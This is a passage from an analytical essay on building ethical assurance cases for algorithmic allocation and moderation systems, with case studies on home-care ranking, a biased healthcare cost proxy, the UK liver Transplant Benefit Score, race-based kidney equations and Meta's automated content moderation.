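A top claim for the home-care model could read: "Version 3 of the ranking model is ethically acceptable for care staff to use in filling the programme's 200 places in 2027." The context would define "acceptable" as PRAISE does, to mean that no affected group could reasonably object. It would also define an urgent need, perhaps as being unable to eat, wash or take medicine safely without daily help. Finally, it would describe the current method, in which a panel of nurses and social workers ranks everyone.

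| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: the people the model selects will gain more from care than those the panel would have selected | Nurses who cannot see either ranking assess the needs of everyone on whom the two lists differ | Need is not the same as benefit; someone too ill to stay at home may gain little |
| Harm: fewer than 5% of those below the cut-off have urgent needs | Nurses try to visit a random 300 of the 800 people below the cut-off | Sixty people do not answer the door, and they may be the most ill |
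| Autonomy: applicants understand the ranking and can correct their records before the authority allocates places | Forty applicants explain the process in their own words; a log shows how staff handled corrections | None of the 40 has dementia, and the authority does not contact relatives |
| Justice: people with equal needs have an equal chance of a place, whatever their ethnicity or neighbourhood | A comparison of ranks among people to whom the nurses gave the same need rating | The comparison covers only applicants; in areas with few doctors, people may never hear of the programme |

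The defeater to the harm claim shows why a case needs more than a list of tests. Suppose the nurses complete 240 of the 300 visits and find four people with urgent needs, or 1.7%, which is well below the limit. If 11 of the 60 people who did not answer also had urgent needs, the total would be 15 out of 300, or 5%, and the claim would fail. The authority could ask the 60 people's doctors about them. It could also narrow the claim to people who answer the door, but that would exclude some of the people the authority most needs to protect.

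Three of the four sub-claims depend on the nurses' judgement. Burr and Leslie point out that one document can support several claims, which saves work. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without checking for a common cause of failure. If the nurses underestimate pain in people who speak little English, the benefit, harm and justice claims could all fail together. A second team, working with interpreters, should reassess some of the same people.

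The justice claim needs evidence about this model. *E-LENS* (2025), a framework that builds ethics cases from users' requirements, requires specific evidence that a system satisfies each principle, and a validator's report alone is not enough. By that standard, the supplier's fairness policy would not support the claim, but the comparison of people with equal needs could. The authority would still have to explain why the nurses' rating is a fair measure of need.

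*E-LENS* places the ethics argument for a model inside an argument about the safety of the whole system, whereas Porter and colleagues treat safety as one part of ethics. Their approach suits the home-care model better, because the model could be safe for everyone it selects and still select them unfairly.

The benefit claim has a different weakness, because it only compares the model with the panel. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often judge AI against existing human or automated systems that nobody certified. If the panel has always favoured articulate applicants, a model could improve on it and still be unfair. The authority therefore also needs the justice claim, with a standard that does not depend on the panel.

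Even if all four sub-claims withstand testing, the authority has to discuss the overall result with the people affected. They might accept the model only if staff can give ten of the 200 places, regardless of ranking, to people whose circumstances the model cannot represent.

### What changes for posts and defendants

A platform that removes posts could keep the same four headings but would have to rewrite every claim under them. The platform can choose how many posts to remove, because posts do not compete for 200 places. The benefit claim would be that fewer people see threats or other violations. The harm claim would need separate limits for false positives and false negatives, because the two kinds of error hurt different people.

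Asking authors to consent to each check would be unworkable, so the autonomy claim would concern whether they learn which rule they broke and can appeal. The justice claim would compare how acceptable posts in different languages or dialects are treated. The context would have to specify the exact version of the rule and whose judgement counts as correct.

For a court risk score, the benefit claim changes most because a judge makes the decision. The court would have to show that judges who see the score detain fewer people without an increase in missed hearings or new offences. The harm claim would cover needless detention, but the court has no equivalent of the nurses' visits, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

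A defendant usually cannot refuse to be scored, so a claim about consent makes little sense. Consent from a regulator is a poor substitute, since the state would be consenting on behalf of someone it may be trying to detain. A better claim would be that defendants can see and dispute the information behind their scores. The writer must also state which measure of fairness the justice claim uses, because some measures conflict.

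Grouping defendants together also causes a problem here. Defendants as a group may benefit if the score leads judges to release more low-risk people, but a defendant whom a judge wrongly detains because of the score is only harmed, and the release of others does not compensate her.

### Using language models to review the argument

Reviewing a large assurance case takes a long time. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. To test whether language models could help, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four existing cases about vehicles, a medical pump and a messaging server. The models checked for unsupported claims, errors in notation, missing information and possible defeaters.

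The test produced 960 reviews, which one of the researchers rated for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when it received step-by-step instructions and an example of a review. It averaged 2.92 without either. The models also scored the quality of the assurance cases, but their agreement was close to chance.

Two claims in the medical pump case had the same label. The claim about the danger of delivering too much of a drug had no evidence beneath it, while the one about delivering too little did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the missing evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked evidence, which could send an engineer looking for a gap that did not exist.

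Yu and colleagues concluded that people still needed to check and refine the reviews. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could do now. The models also often flagged supporting documents as a problem because nobody had supplied them, and even a more capable model cannot judge evidence it has not seen. The test covered only safety and security, so it does not show whether a model would notice that the home-care comparison leaves out people who never applied.

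### Objections to assurance cases

People who start with a conclusion and look for support tend to find it. Burr and Leslie acknowledge a related danger, that a team may build its argument afterwards to fit the evidence it has already selected. They recommend starting early, while the team can still fix a faulty assumption. An early start helps, but it doesn't remove a bias the team already has.

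A stronger safeguard is to decide before a test which result would make the team withdraw its claim, as with the 5% limit for home care. Someone who doesn't want the project to succeed could also write the defeaters. A carers' charity, for instance, might have thought of the unanswered doors before the visits began. An outside assurer can then check whether the authority dealt with the defeaters.

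Another objection is that paperwork can replace inquiry. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, although BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. In a passage quoted by Burr and Leslie, it called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish" and described how the task had become a "tick-box" exercise.

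Burr and Leslie reply that part of the fault lay in the organisation's culture, and that an assurance case works only where people are willing to reflect on what they find. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to refute, since supporters can blame any failure on culture. Burr and Leslie concede that the evidence on whether safety cases improve safety is inconclusive, because catastrophic accidents are too rare for good statistics and industries prepare their cases in different ways.

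They expect similar difficulties with ethical assurance, but the rarity of errors should be less of an obstacle. Platforms wrongly remove posts every day, and the home-care authority could count within a year how many people with urgent needs had missed out. Researchers could compare such errors before and after organisations adopt assurance cases. Porter and colleagues propose the more modest test of whether the process leads to concrete changes that make the outcome fairer. The Dora workshops produced suggestions for such changes, but *Ethics in conversation* does not report whether any hospital adopted them.

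A deeper objection is that ethics does not break down into sub-claims as engineering does. Some philosophers hold that every hard moral case is unique, and that people should judge it by comparing it with clearer cases. If the model ranked a woman 201st because her 84-year-old husband still helps her to wash, all four sub-claims might hold, yet many people would think it wrong for the authority to rely on help that exhausts him.

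Porter and colleagues answer that reasoning from cases can work alongside principles. The authority could read the files just above and below the cut-off and treat any result it could not defend to the applicant as a defeater. The husband's situation might then lead it to add a claim about unpaid carers. The list might still be incomplete, and Burr and Leslie accept that any ethical argument remains open to revision. They consider this an advantage, because some effects of a system appear only once people use it. The authority therefore needs to decide before launch who can reopen the assurance case and what will happen to the woman's application if they do.

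## Checking what a medical allocation score is built to maximise

A model can pass every accuracy test in an assurance case and still rank people by the wrong thing. Even if the home-care model predicted hours of care perfectly, it would give low ranks to the kinds of people the authority had neglected in the past. Better data on past hours would only make the model reproduce that neglect more exactly.

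An assurer can look for this fault in three steps:

1. Name the good that people are sharing, and the reason for giving it to one person before another. In home care the good is a daily visit and the reason is need.
2. Name the target exactly, including the records it comes from and the period it covers.
3. Take people with the same score and compare how strongly the reason applies to each group, using a measure that does not depend on the target.

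If *N* is a measure of need, the gap between groups A and B at score *s* is

gap(*s*) = average *N* in group A at score *s* − average *N* in group B at score *s*.

When the gap is zero, equal scores mean equal need. Calibration does not guarantee this, since a model could be calibrated for hours of care in every neighbourhood and still have a large gap in need between neighbourhoods at the same score.

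### Healthcare costs as a proxy for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured such a gap in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing, appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places were meant for people in poor health, but the software was built to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year. It did not use race as an input.

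The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk. To measure health separately from cost, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes the lower cost largely to barriers that kept Black patients from using services.

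Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated the effect on who received help by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise shows how large the gap was, but it came from the simulated replacements, not from a new model. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* incorrectly presents it as the result of replacing the proxy.

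The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

An insurer could answer that the programme exists to save money, which would make cost the right target. It would then have to state that reason openly in step one, where patients and regulators could object to it. It would also have to explain why it predicted total cost instead of the costs that extra care can prevent, such as those of emergency admissions.

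*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the results came from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not hold elsewhere. The size of the gap may well differ between hospitals, but its cause is more general. The software's developer found a similar bias in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

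In October 2019, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the developer's parent company, asking it to stop using the software unless it could show that the results were not discriminatory. The developer, Optum, responded that the cost prediction was only one of several things for doctors to consider. That defence has some merit, but Obermeyer and colleagues had found that doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

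Reviewers now have standard questions to ask about a model's target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, for example, asks whether the target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". A supplier can answer yes without checking, so an assurer should ask for figures showing how far the target differs from those outcomes or needs.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the stronger criticism that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. That is true if the check tests whether cost reflects the use of services. But a check on whether cost reflects illness equally well in each group would have found the problem, and Obermeyer and colleagues essentially did this.

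### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The UK's liver score has a more defensible target because it directly concerns patients' survival. NHSBT explains that before 2018, the transplant centre nearest the donor usually received the first offer and gave the liver to its sickest suitable patient. NHSBT now uses the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) to offer many livers to named patients anywhere in the country. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

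The TBS compares a patient's forecast survival with the liver on offer to their forecast survival without a transplant, and both forecasts stop at five years, or about 1,826 days. A patient who would live for 20 years after the operation therefore receives no more credit than one who would live for five.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects different age groups. They took the test results and ages of patients the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, added representative synthetic data, and calculated what the TBS would predict. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list.

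| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Difference between these medians | 712 | 1,336 |
| Published median TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the TBS subtracts one forecast from the other for each patient. The median of those individual differences need not equal the difference between the two medians.

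The older group's typical score was nearly twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. Both had a median of 56 on UKELD, a British severity score based on blood tests. Their medians also matched on two versions of MELD, the formula that Germany and the United States use for liver patients.

Predicted survival without a transplant accounts for 598 of the 624 days that separate the age groups in the third row, and predicted survival after a transplant accounts for the other 26. The TBS therefore ranks these patients mainly by how soon it predicts they will die if they stay on the list, which makes it closer to a measure of urgency than its name suggests.

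Attia and colleagues found that this allowed some older patients to reach a TBS high enough for a likely offer even with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very severe disease, for a likely offer.

### What the five-year limit leaves out

In a hypothetical case, one liver is equally suitable for two patients. The first, aged 65, would live nine months without it and ten years with it. The second, aged 35, would live two and a half years without it and 25 years with it.

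| Years gained | 65-year-old | 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the first five years | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Counting the whole of life | 9.25 | 22.5 |

The limit reverses the order, and no improvement in surgery could restore the original order, because the 35-year-old already receives the maximum credit for survival after the transplant. Among the Edinburgh patients, the same limit means that a younger patient with the median forecast of 861 days without a transplant could never score more than 965, well below the older group's median.

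PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that NHSBT chose the five-year limit because it lacked longer-term data when it set up the scheme. The organisations argue that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people and that NHSBT should now give more weight to later years.

It is uncertain how much a longer period would change the ranking. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared the life expectancy of patients with and without a transplant over a period much longer than five years.

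| Age at transplant | Years with a transplant | Years without | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

In these figures, patients in their thirties and forties gained about as much as those in their fifties and sixties, and the youngest adults gained less than either group. This casts doubt on a twofold advantage for older patients, though it doesn't support a general claim that younger patients gain more. The comparison also has weaknesses. Patients who receive transplants differ from those who do not, and the method still stops counting gains after some point, which is most likely to understate the benefit to younger patients.

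A longer forecast would also be less certain, because doctors can observe 15-year survival only in people who had their operations at least 15 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. The exact figures therefore call for caution, but leaving out later years amounts to valuing them at zero. NHSBT could instead calculate everyone's rank using five-, ten- and 15-year forecasts. If the order changed, the choice of period would be an ethical decision that would need to be justified in the assurance case.

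The forecast of how patients would fare without a transplant needs a separate check. If surgeons operate on the sickest patients first, as they generally did under the old scheme, the data omit the deaths those patients would otherwise have suffered. Attia and colleagues warn that such biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate.

In an earlier paper, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of being offered a liver, because the model implausibly predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. For a small tumour, the predicted survival roughly doubled.

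Defenders of the scheme point out that patients with cancer often have more stable livers. This may explain how the pattern entered the data, but it does not justify the prediction, because the simulated patients had the same liver disease before and after the researchers added cancer. The test takes little effort and is useful for any allocation score. An assurer changes one fact about an imaginary patient and asks a doctor whether the score moved in a sensible direction. NHSBT later adjusted the algorithm for cancer patients, and PSC Support and its partners asked whether the change had worked.

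### The case for the scheme

NHSBT chose the TBS after comparing several ways of offering livers. It set up a working group to do this in 2013, and Allen and colleagues describe the simulations that followed. The researchers built their models from registry data and tested them on a separate set of patients. They compared ranking patients by survival on the waiting list, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two, which is the TBS. In the simulations, the TBS led to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the most total years of life.

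In the first two years after launch, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after joining the list improved, while survival after transplant did not get worse. Attia and colleagues criticise the scheme but report that it evened out death rates across age groups. If older patients had been dying more often on the list, giving them a larger share of livers corrected an existing disadvantage. Age may also indicate a risk that UKELD and MELD miss, in which case two patients of different ages with the same blood results do not need a transplant equally urgently.

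These are good reasons to think that the TBS was an improvement, though NHSBT's later monitoring shows a less consistent fall in deaths. They do not settle whether its target is right. According to NHSBT, the working group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from registration. A score designed around survival was likely to do well on those criteria. The simulations could not show whether the criteria gave enough weight to survival beyond five years or to patients' quality of life while they wait.

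That second omission matters to people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood. Some survive for years on the list but are too ill to work. In the joint statement, a patient who received a liver at 39 after more than three years said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another patient, with a different liver disease, described itching so severe that they could hardly sleep. The TBS gives a day spent this ill the same weight as a day in good health, so the longer these patients are expected to survive without a transplant, the lower their priority.

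### The 2025 review of liver allocation

In 2025 NHSBT reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from that September, describes the recommendations in a draft of the review. They included:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for patients with certain diagnoses whom the standard score disadvantages
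- a tool with which patients and doctors could calculate a priority score
- an appeals process, to begin immediately

Ranking by need may change less than it appears to, because the TBS already depends heavily on predicted death without a transplant. The main difference would be how NHSBT measures need and whether age raises it. Including quality of life would be a larger change. PSC Support agrees with the review that no validated tool yet exists to measure quality of life in this setting, and patients would have an incentive to report worse symptoms if their answers affected their rank.

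NHSBT has finished the review but does not appear to have replaced the score. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that work was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-wrote both papers criticising the TBS. In July 2026 NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still presented the TBS as the method in use. PSC Support has reason to worry about the pace, since it reports that some changes agreed under the existing scheme had waited more than five years.

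### Race in estimates of kidney function

The TBS uses age because age helps predict death. For a similar reason, American doctors long used race to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked. Laboratories usually estimate the filtration rate, the volume of blood that the kidneys clean each minute, from the level of creatinine in the blood. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher filtration rates on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. The equations therefore raised the estimate for every Black patient, by about 16% in the version published in 2009.

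The adjustment affected who received a kidney. In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time when their filtration rate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and a longer wait gives them higher priority. Suppose the equation gave a patient a rate of 18 before the adjustment for race. A white patient would qualify at once, but a Black patient's estimate would be 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, which is too high to qualify. The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted rate fell to about 17.3 or dialysis began.

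Supporters of the adjustment could say that it made the estimates more accurate on average. Critics answered that race is a social category, which is a poor guide to an individual's kidney function and has no clear meaning for someone of mixed ancestry. An estimate that is too high makes a Black patient wait longer for a place in the queue, while one that is too low may lead doctors to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily.

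In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Inker and colleagues had refitted it to the data rather than just removing the multiplier from the old equation. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) reported that it still typically underestimated filtration by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 units in others. The old equation had overestimated it by 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 units in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between groups, which is better than choosing which group should bear the error.

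Changing the equation helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that existing patients had lost. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates for listing in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to look for Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier under a race-free calculation, and to apply to have their lost time restored. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system.

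Few organisations that find a fault in a score go back and correct its effects. Even this correction could help only people who were still on a waiting list and whose old test results had been kept. It could not help people who had died, or whose doctors had never referred them because their kidneys seemed too healthy. An assurance case should therefore specify in advance which records the organisation will keep so that it can find and compensate people if the score proves wrong.

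Other specialties have also reconsidered their use of race. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how a panel of the American Thoracic Society rejected the use of race in lung function testing in 2023, after evidence that doctors were missing lung disease in Black patients. But removing an input does not by itself make a score fair, as the care management software showed.

### Rival principles for sharing scarce care

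A wrong equation can be fixed technically, but people who accept every forecast can still disagree about who should get a liver first. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, compared need, utility and benefit in its guide to the 2025 review. Philosophers and doctors also defend equal chances and priority for the young.

| Principle | Who comes first | Argument for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
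| Need | The person likely to die soonest without treatment | Others can wait longer | The liver may give a very sick person little extra life |
| Utility | The person likely to live longest after treatment | Each liver provides the most years of use | The sickest patients may die waiting |
| Total benefit | The person who gains the most extra life | It considers both what happens with treatment and what happens without it | It depends on two uncertain forecasts and ignores who receives the years |
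| Equal chance | Whoever wins a lottery, or has waited longest | Everyone's life has equal value | The winner may gain very little |
| Priority to the young | The person who has had the least life so far | Everyone should have the chance to reach old age | An older person may value the coming years just as much |

Of the two imaginary patients, the 65-year-old would come first if allocation were based on need, and the 35-year-old if it were based on utility, lifetime benefit or priority to the young. A lottery would give each an even chance. The five-year TBS would rank the 65-year-old first, which shows how a limit on follow-up can determine who gets priority without anyone discussing the moral question.

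Need and priority to the young are both principles for helping whoever is worst off, but they define "worst off" differently. Need favours the person closest to death today, while priority to the young favours the person who would have had the shortest life without treatment. The 65-year-old is worse off this year, but has already had 30 years of life that the 35-year-old may never have.

Supporters of maximising total benefit and supporters of equal chances disagree about whether it makes sense to add up gains across different people. The philosopher John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that nobody experiences the sum of several people's losses, and said he would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five. Most people find that conclusion hard to accept, but a milder version is more persuasive. If one patient would gain nine years and another ten,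 the extra year seems a weak reason to give the first no chance at all, especially when the forecasts could easily be wrong by more than a year.

A score built to maximise benefit can also draw on troubling information, because any fact that predicts survival would improve the score, including a patient's behaviour. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* identifies greater benefit from scarce organs as the main advantage of such predictions. But a patient may be predicted to miss appointments because they live far from the hospital or have a job without paid leave, and using that prediction would then penalise them for being poor.

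People disagree even about whether benefit should count. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that a benefit score could prevent the loss of years of life and put cancer patients on the same scale as other patients. It acknowledges that some people feel uncomfortable basing treatment on predicted outcomes after surgery. It considers those outcomes accurately predictable, but the British Liver Trust warns patients that they are hard to predict. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients, students and others, notes that researchers still define benefit in different ways.

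In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel concluded that no single principle was enough and proposed combining several. Their proposal gave adolescents and young adults the highest priority. It ranked infants lower, partly because an adolescent has already formed plans and relationships that death would cut short. Others would reject that ranking, and someone must still decide how much weight each principle gets.

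The UK's liver scheme combines several allocation rules. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come before anyone the TBS ranks, and children have separate arrangements. The TBS applies only to livers donated after brain death, about half the total, while local centres choose who receives the others. NHSBT also randomly selects about one in ten of the livers it offers to non-urgent adults and directs them to patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. Over seven and a half years, this came to 491 of 4,910 livers.

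### Who should choose the target

Developers are essential to this choice because they can show what each principle would do. For the liver scheme, they could simulate a year of offers under need, five-year benefit, lifetime benefit and a weighted lottery, then report deaths, years of life and waiting times by age and diagnosis. But the simulation cannot determine how many extra deaths among older patients are acceptable in order to give younger patients more years of life. A developer who picks one target decides this for everyone on the list, and patients may never learn that there was a choice.

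A recent change to UK heart allocation shows that people outside the allocating body can get its priorities reconsidered. Urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgent adults, partly because adults had priority for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. On 2 December 2026, after criticism from doctors and families and debate in Parliament, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) announced that it would offer suitable adult hearts to urgent children first. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHSBT expects child heart transplants to rise by a third. More accurate predictions could not have produced this change, because the old rule put children behind adults for these hearts whatever the predictions were.

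Public pressure is an imperfect guide to choosing a target. Sick children attract sympathy and have parents to campaign for them. A 60-year-old whose liver failed after years of heavy drinking may have neither. Some of the adults who now wait longer for a heart may not know the rule has changed. A body that sets a target should therefore seek out people who would lose under each option and hear from them before it decides.

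NHSBT's organ advisory groups now need at least one patient present before they can make decisions, according to the Implementation Steering Group for Organ Utilisation (2026), which oversaw reforms to transplant services. But one patient cannot speak for both the 65-year-old and the 35-year-old. When deciding how much age should count, the group would need to hear from both and publish its reasons in terms that the patient who loses priority could understand and dispute.

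## Measuring the errors of automated content moderation

A social media platform usually writes its own rules, so it can easily define its model's task as finding the posts that break them. Counting the model's mistakes is harder, because violations are rare and people disagree about many of them. An assurance case needs separate samples to estimate how many acceptable posts the platform removed and how many violations it left up.

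### Why rare violations lead to many wrongful removals

Suppose people publish one billion posts and 0.1% of them break a rule. A model catches 90% of those violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other posts, and the platform removes every flagged post.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900,000 | 999,000 | 1,899,000 |
| Left up | 100,000 | 998,001,000 | 998,101,000 |
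| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The model leaves 99.9% of acceptable posts alone, but its precision is about 47%, so more than half of its removals are mistakes. The screening model in the first section wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable posts, a hundred times the share here, but had the same precision because violations in that example were also a hundred times as common.

To reach 90% precision while still catching as many violations, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 acceptable posts. The platform could remove only the posts that the model rates as most likely to be violations, but it would miss more violations. It could also have people check every flagged post before removing it. At a minute per post, this would take almost 4,000 eight-hour shifts, and the 100,000 violations that the model missed would stay up.

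### Drawing the samples and labelling them

An evaluator can estimate the numbers in the table in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of removed posts, to estimate precision.
2. Draw another random sample from the posts that the model left alone, to estimate what it missed.
3. Have two trained people label each post separately, without seeing the model's decision.
4. Measure how often they agree, and send their disagreements to someone with more expertise.
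5. Report the results by language, rule and severity, with the margin of error for each.

The sample of removed posts can be fairly small, since 2,000 would be enough to estimate the model's precision to within about two percentage points. The platform has to keep copies of what it removes, and the evaluator should sample from all removals, including those that nobody appealed.

Finding missed violations takes far more work. Only about one in 10,000 of the untouched posts breaks the rule, so a random sample of 10,000 would often contain no violations. Labellers would have to read about a million posts to find 100.

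Evaluators can reduce the work by checking suspicious posts more heavily. Suppose they take the ten million untouched posts that the model rated most suspicious, check 10,000 of them and find 80 violations. Each checked post represents 1,000 others, which gives an estimate of 80,000. They also check 50,000 of the remaining 988 million posts and find one violation, which represents about 19,800 more. In general,

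missed violations = sum over groups of (posts in group ÷ posts checked) × violations found.

The estimated total is close to the true 100,000, and the labellers have read 60,000 posts instead of a million. But a single post in the larger group accounts for a fifth of the estimate. If the labellers had found three violations in that group instead of one, the estimate would have been about 139,000. The uncertainty is greatest for violations that the model rated as not at all suspicious, such as threats in slang it was not trained on.

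Labellers' mistakes matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a million untouched posts include 100 real violations. A labeller who wrongly marks one acceptable post in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Someone else therefore has to check every post that a labeller marks as a violation.

Simple agreement between labellers can also mislead. Suppose two people label 1,000 posts, each marks 100 as violations, and they agree on 60 of those. They also agree on 860 acceptable posts, so their overall agreement is 92%. Yet they agree on only 60 of the 140 posts that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

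κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Zero would mean no better than chance, and one would mean perfect agreement.

To report results for each language and rule, an evaluator needs a large enough sample of each. A random sample of 2,000 removals might include only ten in Amharic, so the evaluator would have to sample Amharic posts separately. The evaluator also needs to account for reach and severity, since one missed death threat may do more harm than a thousand missed adverts for fake watches. Meta has published a measure of reach called prevalence, which estimates the share of all views that go to violating content, so a violation counts for more when more people see it. A comparable measure for wrongful removals would have to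 estimate how many people would have seen each post if it had stayed up.

### Meta's claim that its models beat human reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Citing the Financial Times, Wallace (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June Meta was sending roughly half of its review requests to large language models instead of people, and that it aimed to automate 90% or more of the work for some categories of violation by the end of the year.

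The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that the 90% goal applies only to specific formats, although the headline suggests it covers all moderation. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the plan, and the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

Meta claims that the new systems are also better than people. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that in its latest tests "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans", while finding 10% more violations. This may well be true, since reviewers get tired, work quickly and often judge posts from countries they don't know. The two figures are more convincing together than alone, because a platform can catch more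 violations by removing more posts, but that usually increases the number of wrongful removals.

The statement does not give the error rates. A 13% reduction in mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7% if human reviewers were wrong about 10% of posts, or almost 35% if they were wrong about 40%. The statement also does not specify whether "mistakes" includes violations that the systems left up, who decided which answers were correct, or whether the test posts resembled the ones people publish.

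An average can also hide a group for whom the model is worse. If a test has 9,000 posts in English and 1,000 in a less common language, the average mostly reflects how the model does on the English posts.

| | Human errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| English (9,000 posts) | 900 | 720 |
| Other language (1,000 posts) | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller language. Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. A few employees' accounts cannot establish an error rate, but they are a good reason to ask Meta for its results by language.

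A model's mistakes can also spread more widely than a reviewer's. If one reviewer misreads a slogan, a colleague may still read it correctly, but a model that misreads it may remove every post containing it within minutes. The total number of mistakes depends on the number of reviews too. If cheaper reviews led Meta to carry out twice as many, it would make 74% more mistakes even with a 13% lower error rate.

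The comparison may not cover the systems that make some of the most damaging errors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that when the New York Times asked about five wrongly banned accounts, Meta's spokesman said older tools had banned them. People affected by a mistake have little reason to care which tool made it, so a claim about the safety of a platform's moderation should cover every system that can restrict a post or account, including spam filters, fraud detection and network security.

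### Restrictions during Brazil's election

In late September 2026, Meta briefly blocked the campaign page of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, from running political adverts. On the same day, it removed an Instagram profile that had just published a popular video about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and political scandals. Meta later reversed both decisions. According to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026), Meta told the campaign that some of the page's activities broke its rules but did not say which activities or which rules.

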